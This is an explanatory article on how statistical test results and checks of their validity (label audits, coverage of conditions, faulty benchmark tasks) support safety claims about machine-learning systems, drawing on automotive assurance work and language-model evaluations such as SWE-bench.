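# Primary and secondary evidence for AI safety claims: measuring a result and checking that the measurement is valid

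## Safety claims, evidence, and evidence about evidence

A safety claim about an AI system usually rests on a measurement. Engineers run the system on a set of test cases, count the failures, and argue from the count that the system is safe enough to use. The count is primary evidence, a result that bears directly on the claim. Its weight depends partly on whether people labelled the test cases correctly. An audit of those labels is secondary evidence, a result that bears on whether the primary evidence is valid. This form of the distinction comes from research on machine learning in road vehicles, where Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, combined the two kinds of evidence using Subjective Logic, a calculus that divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

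Herd and Burton's opening example is a neural network that detects pedestrians and gets 99% of a benchmark test set right. They argue that even if the rest of the car can cope with the other 1%, this result may not be enough to support a safety argument. The images must also be labelled correctly and resemble the streets where the car will drive, in roughly the right proportions. The people who chose the images must have understood those streets well enough to know what to include. The network must behave the same way in the car as on the test bench.

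The figure also has to measure the right thing. Accuracy counts missed pedestrians and false alarms equally, although a miss is usually more dangerous. In Herd and Burton's experiment on German traffic signs, construction signs make up 480 of the 12,629 test images, so a network that missed all of them and got everything else right would still have 96% accuracy. Recall, the share of construction signs that the network finds, is the measure that matters there. Their network found 470 of the 480, a recall of about 98%.

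### The claim as a contract

Before anyone can judge whether 99% is good enough, someone has to write down what the detector must do. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, takes the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" and lists what it leaves open: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. He writes the completed requirement as a contract. Let A stand for the assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the vehicle, G for the guarantees on the output, and M for the model:

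for every input i, if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds.

Nobody can prove this for every input a car might meet, and any realistic model will sometimes violate it. Burton therefore adds a target, which he calls the acceptance criterion. Among inputs that satisfy A, weighted by how often each occurs in use, the share on which G holds must reach the target. The idea of a numerical criterion comes from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on hazards caused by a function's limits even when nothing has broken.

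Testers can only estimate that share, so the claim needs a fourth part, a required level of confidence. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Burton and Herd take this part from an international standard on assurance, which defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits both the values of some property and the uncertainty about whether the values stay within those limits. In *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (2024), Herd, Zacchi and Burton turn this definition into a procedure. They compute a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the evidence, and judge the claim by the range's lower end.

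A full claim for the pedestrian detector might read (with invented numbers): "By day or under street lighting, in dry weather and with a working camera, the detector finds any person within 50 metres who is at least half visible, in at least 99.9% of encounters, and the evidence supports that rate with 95% confidence." The benchmark score appears to fall short of the 99.9% target, and it has no stated connection to weather, distance or the camera's condition.

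In their contract for construction signs, Herd and colleagues assume a correctly operating camera, nominal noise and weather within the specification. The contract's guarantees do not apply when these assumptions fail, which is a concern because cameras get dirty and weather changes. Herd and colleagues therefore add a separate claim that measures in the car must detect the violation and switch the function off. This claim needs its own evidence, because recall measured on good images does not show whether those measures work.

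Claims of this form predate machine learning in cars. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010), which covers off-the-shelf equipment in air traffic services, rejects a requirement that only limits the "corruption" of radar data, because testers cannot look for corruption until someone has defined it. Its example replacement allows a probability of at most 6 in 10,000 per hour that a reported position is wrong by between 2 and 10 nautical miles. For agents built on language models, *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) defines a "risk contract" that caps the probability of a violation, at a stated confidence, for a named distribution of cases. The four parts are the same, but operating conditions comparable to dry weather for a car are much harder to identify for a language-model agent.

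### From the test set to the road

Suppose n test cases satisfy the assumptions, and on k of them the model's output lacks the property that the testers measure, P. The safety argument then depends on this approximation:

k / n ≈ the probability, in use, that G fails when A holds.

The left side of the equation is the estimated failure rate, and the right side is the actual failure rate. Herd and Burton call both sides failure rates but print them as success rates; subtracting each side from one gives the failure rates. They locate the whole difficulty in the "≈" sign, and use "assurance uncertainty" to mean a lack of knowledge about how far apart the two rates are.

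The two sides can differ for several reasons. The left side uses P and the right side uses G because engineers usually cannot observe the guarantee during development. "The car avoids hazardous actions" is a guarantee, while recall is a property they can measure, and someone has to argue that high enough recall brings about the guarantee. The left side also counts each test case once, while the right side weights each input by how often the car encounters it. Burton points out that nobody can fully characterise that distribution for something as complex as driving, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

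The weighting can matter a lot, as a made-up example shows. A detector is tested on 10,000 images, each with a pedestrian in it, 9,000 from daytime and 1,000 from night. It misses 45 pedestrians by day (0.5%) and 55 by night (5.5%), or 100 in all, for an estimated failure rate of 1%. If half of the car's real encounters with pedestrians happen at night, the rate on the road is 3%.

Testing a finite number of images also leaves sampling uncertainty. With 100 misses in 10,000 images, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. A million images with the same proportion of misses would narrow the interval to roughly 0.98% to 1.02%. But if the new images have the same mix of day and night as the original ones, the estimate will stay near 1% even though the miss rate on the road is 3%.

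So doubts about validity require a different kind of work, such as finding out when people actually cross the road. Burton and Herd use a scale from the economist Sheila Dow to separate these doubts from statistical uncertainty. Its lower levels cover chance variation and degrees of belief, where confidence intervals are useful. The third level concerns whether the evidence behind a probability is complete, which Burton and Herd read as its validity. At the fourth, people cannot assume that they know how the system and its surroundings are structured. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* gives the example of a robustness score with a known confidence interval. Even if the interval is narrow, confidence in the safety argument suffers if nobody can show that the score relates to the claim or that the sampling assumptions behind the interval hold.

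Choosing better test cases is also hard. Pass rates would be a good guide if failures were equally likely on every input and the tests covered enough of the inputs, but Burton notes that machine-learning failures are not spread evenly. He wants test sets that both represent the input space and expose failures, but these aims can conflict. A set with many rare, difficult scenes will find more faults than a typical one, but it will give a worse estimate of how often the car fails unless someone reweights the results.

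### The two layers and the three levels of doubt

The interval around a failure rate is part of the primary evidence. "One per cent, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 1.2%" is a single result, since the interval can be computed from the same counts as the rate, under the usual sampling assumptions. Herd and Burton list sample size among the secondary factors. This is defensible, but it blurs the difference between uncertainty that more of the same testing would reduce and uncertainty that it would not. The term "secondary evidence" is most useful for evidence that addresses the second kind of uncertainty, such as an audit of the labels, a comparison of the test images with real traffic, or a check on the scoring program.

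Herd and Burton sort the doubts into three levels: the model, the data, and the specification of inputs and task. A claim about the model's performance is only as reliable as the data used to train and test it, and a claim about the data is only as reliable as the specification's description of the world the data should cover.

At the level of the model, behaviour on the tested inputs may not carry over to slightly different ones, or to the machine in the car. Engineers often prune a network to fit cheaper hardware, or run it at lower numerical precision, so the deployed model is not quite the one they tested. Herd and Burton's example of secondary evidence at this level is calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They suggest that poor calibration can cause misclassifications and so bias recall. The connection to recall seems weak, because recall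 already counts any sign the network misses, and a badly calibrated confidence score does not make that count wrong. Calibration may still help indicate whether the result would hold under a different threshold or different conditions.

Data can also have more familiar flaws. Annotators make mistakes, which may be concentrated in certain classes of image. Test images may come from a different country than the one where the car will drive, or overlap with the training set. Synthetic images reduce the labelling problem because whoever generates a scene knows what is in it. However, Burton and Herd warn in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that synthetic images are more likely to match real conditions poorly.

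A mistake in the specification can make every check below it look fine. If the specification omits people on electric scooters, a test set built from it will contain none, but an audit can still find every label correct, and a coverage check against the same specification will find nothing missing. Specifications also become outdated as streets change. For a pedestrian detector, Burton and Herd identify an incomplete understanding of what constitutes a pedestrian as a source of potentially severe uncertainty. Two of their remedies are to require the detector to find all obstacles, human or not, and to restrict the conditions in which it operates. Changing the claim in these ways, without changing the evidence, is sometimes the easiest way to deal with a doubt about validity, but people who think of assurance as collecting more evidence may overlook it.

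### Older forms of the idea

Software safety engineers had separated the two kinds of evidence well before this. The Civil Aviation Authority published SW 01, its rule on software in air traffic systems, in December 2002, and it remains part of the *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019). SW 01 is associated with the terms "direct evidence" and "backing evidence", which correspond roughly to primary and secondary evidence.

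The 2010 guidance treats testing as the "primary evidence" that equipment meets its safety requirements, and it also requires whoever prepares the submission to check that each item of evidence is relevant, adequate and credible. Test results for one device count for another only if the applicant can show that their hardware and software are identical, since devices with the same part number sometimes contain different software versions. The guidance does not cover requirements stricter than 1 failure in 100,000 hours, on the grounds that the evidence it prescribes is not credible beyond that point.

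In a safety case, engineers set out step by step why the evidence shows that their system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. In the experience of Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, people writing safety cases put anything that might bear on safety into one long argument, and reviewers then struggled to see which parts were weak. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), they proposed splitting the safety case into two linked documents: a safety argument that covers only hazards and their controls, and a confidence argument that gives the reasons to believe the safety argument.

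Their list of ways a software test can fail to support a claim resembles an early catalogue of secondary evidence. The test cases may not capture the requirement, or may cover too little. The oracle, which decides whether a test passes, may be faulty. Testers may depart from the procedure or accidentally test the wrong version, and results may be corrupted before analysis. Hawkins and colleagues sort such problems by whether the evidence is trustworthy (free from flaws) and whether it is appropriate (suited to the claim), and note that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue.

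One of their examples is a hypothetical insulin pump whose safety argument relies on the design document. The confidence argument has to cover the possibility that a word processor corrupted the file. Two reasons to discount this are that nobody has reported such a defect and that tests of the pump would expose a discrepancy. A different problem arises if a patient alters the pump, because even an error-free document could then describe the wrong device.

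A confidence argument is broader than secondary evidence. It has to justify the evidence, the context (such as the completeness of the hazard list), and the inference that a pump is safe if every listed hazard is under control. Hawkins and colleagues attach a separate part of the confidence argument to each of these assertions, at a marked "assurance claim point". *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) applies these markers to machine learning, where they indicate that an argument needs further support for how developers managed the data and trained the model.

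### One result, two roles

"Primary" and "secondary" describe what a result does in an argument, so the same result can be either. Suppose auditors relabel 500 of the pedestrian images and find 10 errors. The 2% error rate is secondary evidence for the claim that the detector is safe, but primary evidence for the claim that at most 4% of the labels are wrong. As primary evidence, it has its own sampling uncertainty, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 3.6%. It also needs secondary evidence about whether the auditors picked the 500 images at random, whether they saw the original labels first and drifted towards agreeing with them, and who is right when an auditor and an annotator disagree.

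A panel of experts could check the auditors, but someone could then ask how reliable the panel is. Burton and Herd describe the same regress in statistics, borrowing the name "uncertainty escalator" for it. One can question a probability by asking about its significance, question the significance by asking what supports the assumed structure, and then ask how well that structure is known. Hawkins and colleagues accept that in many cases engineers could produce additional evidence forever, and they leave the stopping point to a judgement of effort against risk. Quantifying confidence does not end the regress, because the confidence figure also needs evidence to support it. *Safe AI* (2022) argues that without strong evidence that such figures are trustworthy, there is no plausible justification for safety engineering to rely on the methods that produce them.

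## Test results and their sampling uncertainty

The traffic-sign network that Herd and Burton tested found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 97.9%. A different 480 signs from the same roads would probably have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians can estimate this sampling uncertainty if each sign is drawn at random from the signs that the claim covers and the results on different signs are independent.

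In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) build the first condition into the quantity they estimate, the probability of misclassification per random input. The random inputs are drawn according to the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use.

### From a count to an interval

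Let p be the probability that the network finds a sign. A particular sequence of r successes and s failures then has probability p^r × (1 − p)^s. Suppose that before the test every value of p between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of each value after the test is proportional to that same expression. The area under it is r! s! / (r + s + 1)!, and dividing by this area makes the total probability one:

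f(p) = (r + s + 1)! / (r! s!) × p^r × (1 − p)^s.

This is the Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. Its mean is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), so the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure. For 470 successes and 10 failures, the mean is 97.7%, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 96.2% to 98.9%.

The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval needs no prior. Its lower end is the value of p at which 470 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the value at which 470 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Here it runs from 96.2% to 99.0%.

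Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that p lies in the Beta interval. The exact interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated tests. People often misread the exact interval as having a 95% probability of containing p, but with 480 signs the two intervals are so close that the mistake makes little difference.

### Comparing the bound with the target

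Suppose the claim requires a recall of at least 97%. The measured 97.9% is above the target, but the interval extends down to 96.2%, so a network that falls short could plausibly have produced this result. Comparing only the point estimate with the target gives little protection against accepting such a network, because one whose true recall is just under 97% would score above 97% in about half of all tests.

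Requiring the lower bound to meet the target limits how often such a network passes. The limit is about 2.5% if the bound is the lower end of a central 95% interval, and about 5% if it is a one-sided 95% bound. The one-sided bound for the sign network is higher, at 96.5%, but still below the target. Anyone making the claim should state which bound they used. With three times as many signs and the same proportion of misses (30 in 1,440), the one-sided bound would be 97.2% and the network would pass.

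Many safety claims depend on more than one estimate. *Uncertainty in Demonstrating Requirements* (Lee, 2015) works through common cases using both classical and Bayesian methods. Its last example is an accident sequence, where uncertainty about each step adds to uncertainty about the accident. A narrow interval for recall may therefore do little to reduce uncertainty about crash risk if nobody knows how often a missed sign leads to a crash.

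### When nothing fails

If each of n independent trials fails with probability q, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n (the rule of three). The Beta distribution gives almost the same answer, 3/(n + 1).

The earlier pedestrian claim required detection in 99.9% of encounters, with 95% confidence. Supporting that claim takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, by the rule of three. A test plan that allows one miss needs about 4,740 encounters, and one that allows two needs about 6,300.

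The same reasoning applies to distance. If collisions happen at a constant average rate of one every m kilometres, the chance of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−d/m), which reaches 5% when d is about 3m. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) apply this to an average of 3.85 million km between collisions. To show with 95% confidence that it does at least this well, a car must drive about 11.6 million km (3 × 3.85 million) without a collision.

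Even a car that is safer than the target may fail this test. A car that exactly meets the target has a 5% chance of covering the distance without a collision. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A developer who expects its car to be only slightly safer than the target needs a much longer test that allows for some collisions.

The formula also depends on strong assumptions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists those of the Poisson model, which underlies an example in ISO 21448 about automatic emergency braking. The model assumes that two events practically never coincide, that the expected number of events grows in proportion to the distance, and that events are independent. A software update halfway through the test can break the second assumption, as can a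 move from motorways to city streets.

The target in that example is also an estimate, calculated by dividing the total distance vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. The standard suggests using the most demanding plausible value for each. Betschinske and colleagues note that a more conservative benchmark generally requires more testing.

For deaths, the required test distances become impractical. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, notes that fatal accidents may happen less than once in 100 million km. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low takes at least 300 million km without a death, and in principle the count starts again with each new software release. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, estimate that tests for deaths and injuries require hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes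 hundreds of billions, which would take existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years to drive.

### Learning from near misses

A collision count leaves out near misses, which are much more common. Extreme value methods use near misses to estimate how often collisions happen. Analysts choose a threat metric, such as time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if both vehicles keep their present course and speed. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes one version, in which analysts reverse the metric's sign so that larger values mean more danger, then fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the tail of a distribution. A time to collision of zero is a crash, so the part of the curve beyond zero gives the probability of a crash.

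If a near miss means a time to collision below u seconds, the curve implies that a near miss becomes a collision with probability

(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ sets how slowly its tail dies away. Multiplying by the number of near misses per kilometre gives a collision rate.

The estimate is very sensitive to ξ. With an invented threshold of 1.5 seconds and an invented scale of 0.3 seconds, about 1 near miss in 1,000 becomes a collision if ξ = −0.1, and about 1 in 58 if ξ = 0.1. With 100 near misses to fit, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data would barely separate these two estimates, which differ by a factor of 18.

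The method has had some success when checked against real crash data. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) used data from a 250,000 km field test, about a fiftieth of the 11.6 million km above, and got estimates that were reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes applications to footage from drones and street cameras, and to sensor data from automated vehicles in three American cities.

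However, the estimate depends on the threat metric. Åsljung compared several in his thesis and found that one based on the point where a collision becomes unavoidable worked best. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used sensor data from Waymo's automated vehicles. Its model predicted too many near misses at severe thresholds and too few at milder ones, and some observed counts fell outside the model's 95% intervals. Overestimating severe near misses errs on the side of safety, but the method extrapolates from that end of the scale.

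The most important assumption is that a collision is a more extreme version of a near miss. This is plausible for a car that follows too closely, but much less so for one whose detector never registers a pedestrian, because we learn little about that failure from near misses in which the car detected someone and braked late. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed a range of ways to reduce test driving, found substantial gaps in all of them, and concluded that none could fully replace test driving.

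### Related questions in language-model tests

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies standard survey and experimental statistics to language model tests, treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set of possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Nobody draws questions from such a set, so in practice the interval applies to questions that the same people might have written in the same way.

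Scores on different questions are not independent when the questions share a source, such as one passage of text or one problem translated into several languages. A model that misreads a passage will tend to get all the questions about it wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when both scores are above the average or both are below it.

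DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points on it, against 0.44 from the simple formula, so the test is only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two standard errors were nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.46. Because the size of the correction varies between tests, evaluators have to estimate it from the data.

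The correction can change whether a model passes a safety test, as in this example with invented numbers. Testers send a model 500 harmful requests, made up of 50 scenarios worded 10 ways each, and the model complies with 25. The failure rate is 5%, and the safety claim allows at most 8%. The simple formula gives a standard error of 0.97 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 3.1% to 6.9%. The whole interval is below 8%, so the model appears to pass.

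But all 25 failures come from six scenarios, with 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1 failures. The clustered standard error uses the squared difference between each scenario's failure count and the average of 0.5. These squares add up to 126.5 across all 50 scenarios, so the standard error is √126.5 / 500, or 2.25 percentage points. The interval now runs from 0.6% to 9.4%, and the model no longer passes. The 500 requests give about as much precision as 94 independent ones.

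Testers can also plan for this effect. If each group has m questions and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, grouping multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect. In the invented test, ρ is about 0.48.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the formula against real results by repeatedly drawing tests of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 templates and one variant of each, and 9.2 points with 10 templates and 10 variants of each. The simple 95% intervals had almost the same width in both designs, and with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

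Correcting the intervals afterwards works poorly when the test items come from few groups. Qiu resampled whole templates from the 10-template tests, and the intervals still contained the true score only 85% of the time. He also drew 40 tasks from a single code repository in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. There the intervals never contained the target score, because resampling a single repository returns the same 40 tasks every time.

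Estimating ρ beforehand, from a pilot or earlier models' results, and widening the intervals to match brought coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated tests. This worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage as low as 76%. That is a concern for safety tests, because an attacker can often try many times and needs to succeed only once.

### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

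A language model may answer the same question differently on each run. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. Running every question K times divides only the second part by K. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly over the questions, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

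Testers should average the runs of each question and count the average as one result. If a model answers 100 questions ten times each without a failure, counting every run separately gives 1,000 trials, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3%. But if the model nearly always repeats its behaviour on a given question, the data support an upper bound of about 3%.

A model's sampling temperature controls how varied its answers are. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce randomness unless the claim is about the model at the lower temperature. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature changes the expected score from 67% to 75%.

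Testing two models on the same requests gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, which is useful when the test is small, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Suppose a model fails on 25 of 500 unrelated requests, and on 15 of 500 after a new safeguard is added. If the two tests used separate sets of requests, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from −0.4 to 4.4 percentage points, so the safeguard might not have helped. If both tests used the same requests and the model failed on 12 of them both times, then 13 requests got better and 3 got worse, and the interval would run from 0.4 to 3.6 points.

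Under assumptions that Miller calls reasonable, even a paired test needs 969 independent questions to detect a difference of 3 points 80% of the time.

### Small tests

Many specialised tests have few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that intervals of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors are unsuitable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that the mean score is roughly normally distributed only when the sample is large. If a model passes every question, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point.

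The table compares 95% intervals for the failure rate in two tests, one of 20 cases with no failures and one of the 480 construction signs with 10 misses. The Wilson interval is an approximation designed for proportions.

| Method | 0 failures in 20 | 10 failures in 480 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 0.8% to 3.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 1.1% to 3.8% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.1% to 3.8% |
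| Exact binomial | 0% to 16.8% | 1.0% to 3.8% |

In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Beta interval and consider the exact interval too wide. For a safety claim, the exact interval seems easier to defend, since its coverage never drops below the stated level and the extra width is usually small.

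Their main simulation also favours the Beta interval somewhat, because it draws the true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, matching the interval's uniform prior. When they changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal approximation. For small tests with grouped questions, even clustered standard errors gave poor coverage, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

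A stronger prior would narrow the interval further, but Bowyer and colleagues avoid this because the choice of prior can be arbitrary. In a safety argument, a prior that favours low failure rates also assumes part of what the test is supposed to show, so it needs separate evidence.

### Choosing after seeing the results

All of these intervals assume that the testers fixed the plan before they saw any results. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a safety prompt on 500 fresh cases each, and every version has a true failure rate of 5%. The best version might fail only 16 times, or 3.2%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 4.8%. That bound is below the true rate, even though the arithmetic is correct. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the 20 is too low can reach 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The simplest remedy is to choose a version and then test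 it again on new cases.

A similar problem arises when a developer decides during a test how long to continue it. If a car has a collision before it reaches 11.6 million km, for example, its developer might continue to 18.3 million km, where one collision would be acceptable, and after a second collision to 24.2 million km, where two would be. If any one of these distances were fixed in advance, a car that only just fails to meet the target would have a 5% chance of passing. With three chances to pass, its overall probability is about 9%, and each further extension would raise it. A developer who wants the option to continue can use a sequential test, which sets stricter limits at each stage to keep the total at 5%.

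### Errors that the interval leaves out

An interval covers only the variation between samples, even when the plan is fixed and the cases are independent. In Qiu's SWE-bench experiment, choosing repositories with equal probability regardless of size made the average score 3 to 4 points lower than the score on the full set. As with the day and night images, drawing more tasks by the same rule would not have removed the error.

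Faults in labels or scoring can also make the calculated upper bound too low. If a scoring program detects only half of a model's failures, 3,000 cases with no recorded failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.2%, not 0.1%. Nobody can tell from the 3,000 results how many failures the program missed, so someone has to check the program itself.

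## Checks on test data and scoring

A measured failure rate depends on the system and on the test's choice of cases, their labels, the tasks, and the program that marks the answers. Other people can inspect these materials without running the system again, but what they find depends heavily on which items they inspect.

### Label audits

Auditors usually draw test items at random, relabel them without seeing the original labels, and count the disagreements. This gives an error rate for the labels, but auditors can't use that rate alone to correct the system's failure rate, because wrong labels can raise or lower it.

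The network discussed earlier found 470 of 480 construction signs, a measured recall of 97.9%. If five of its ten misses are really speed-limit signs that annotators labelled as construction signs, the network was right about those five, and its true recall is 470 out of 475, or 98.9%. If annotators instead labelled ten real construction signs as something else, and the network made the same mistake, those ten were left out of the count, and the true recall is 470 out of 490, or 95.9%. With a target of 97%, the network still passes in the first case, but in the second the labelling errors hide the fact that it fails.

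An engineer who rechecks only the ten misses can find the first kind of error but not the second. Checking ten images takes a few minutes, but the corrections can only raise the score. The second kind of error is among the 12,149 images with other labels. A random sample of 500 would probably contain none of the ten mislabelled signs, so it helps to start with suspicious images, such as those that a different network classifies as construction signs.

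*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates how many labels are wrong in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong, and crowd workers then checked them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The confirmed errors imply an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets, and at least 6% for the validation images of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. The true rates could be higher because the algorithm may have missed some errors.

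### Coverage of the conditions of use

A test can't show how a system handles conditions missing from the test set, even if every label is correct. Burton recommends choosing test inputs by equivalence class (a group of inputs that the system should handle in the same way) and adding edge cases. Engineers measure a test set's coverage by listing the conditions the system will meet and counting how many appear in the set.

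The list of conditions has to cover the equipment and its users as well as the surroundings. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* gives the example of a cancer-screening system whose performance may vary with the type and configuration of the X-ray machine. Another of its examples, a model that predicts deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care, is highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand and capacity. A test set from one hospital in one month could therefore cover every age group and still miss an important condition.

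Failures often occur only when several conditions combine, such as a child, rain and darkness. Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations that occur at least once in the test set. If a pedestrian detector's engineers list five factors (light, weather, road type, pedestrian type and degree of occlusion) with three values each, there are 243 complete combinations. There are 10 ways to choose two factors and 9 pairs of values for each choice, which gives 90 pairs to cover. The same calculation for three factors gives 270 combinations.

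Eleven well-chosen scenes are enough to cover all 90 pairs. Each scene contains 10 three-way combinations, so those 11 scenes cover at most 110 of the 270 three-way combinations, and a detector that fails only on children in the rain at night could pass all of them. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list of factors and the number of factors combined. It also doesn't measure how often the system fails, since one image is enough to count a combination as covered.

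*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (2021), by Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, uses the same idea to compare datasets, by finding the combinations that occur in one and not in the other. For a safety claim, the most useful comparison is between the test set and a record of real use. If combinations that are absent from the test make up a share w of real use, and the measured failure rate m is right for everything else, the true failure rate lies between

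(1 − w)m and (1 − w)m + w.

With m = 1% and w = 3%, the range is from 0.97% to 3.97%. The true rate is probably above 1%, because conditions that are rare in a dataset tend to be difficult, but the coverage check alone is not enough to show this.

Herd and Burton treat data coverage as a ratio of successes to failures, like recall, which lets them describe it with a Beta distribution. A Beta distribution seems a poor fit when engineers check every combination on a fixed list. If 81 of 90 pairs are present, coverage is exactly 90%, and the remaining doubt is whether the list is right.

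### Faulty tasks

In tests of language models, the "label" is often a program that checks whether the model completed a task. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each based on a bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project. The model is given the report or request and changes the code, and it succeeds only if the new code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 from an older one by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and removing those with known kinds of fault.

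OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The auditors found material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In 26 other tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. One of these came from a code change that fixed three separate issues, but the description covered only one. The remaining 7 tasks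 had various other faults.

The figure of 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks the auditors checked, which they chose because o3 had struggled with them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The other 362 tasks may also have faults, but probably of a different kind. Their tests cannot be so strict that o3 usually failed them, though they could be loose enough for wrong solutions to pass. Like the engineer who rechecks only the misses, the auditors looked where they would find errors that lower the score.

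If no model could solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. A model that scored 80.9% without solving any of the faulty tasks would have solved about 97% of the rest. The apparent plateau may therefore be due more to the faulty tasks than to the limits of the models.

If a developer claims that a coding assistant is reliable, faulty tasks of this kind make its evidence look weaker than it is. They matter for safety when the developer claims that a model is too weak at autonomous programming to be dangerous, because they then give false reassurance. Such claims arise in practice, since OpenAI tracks these capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models.

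OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and then audited that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running its tests and inspecting the code, before a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The researcher-led review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

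Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 10% of those are broken, the engineers' total rises from 249 to about 293, or 40% of the benchmark. Since the engineers saw only flagged tasks, nobody can tell how often they would have called a sound task broken. Including a random sample of unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which they were, would have helped estimate both how many broken tasks the filter missed and how often the engineers rejected sound ones.

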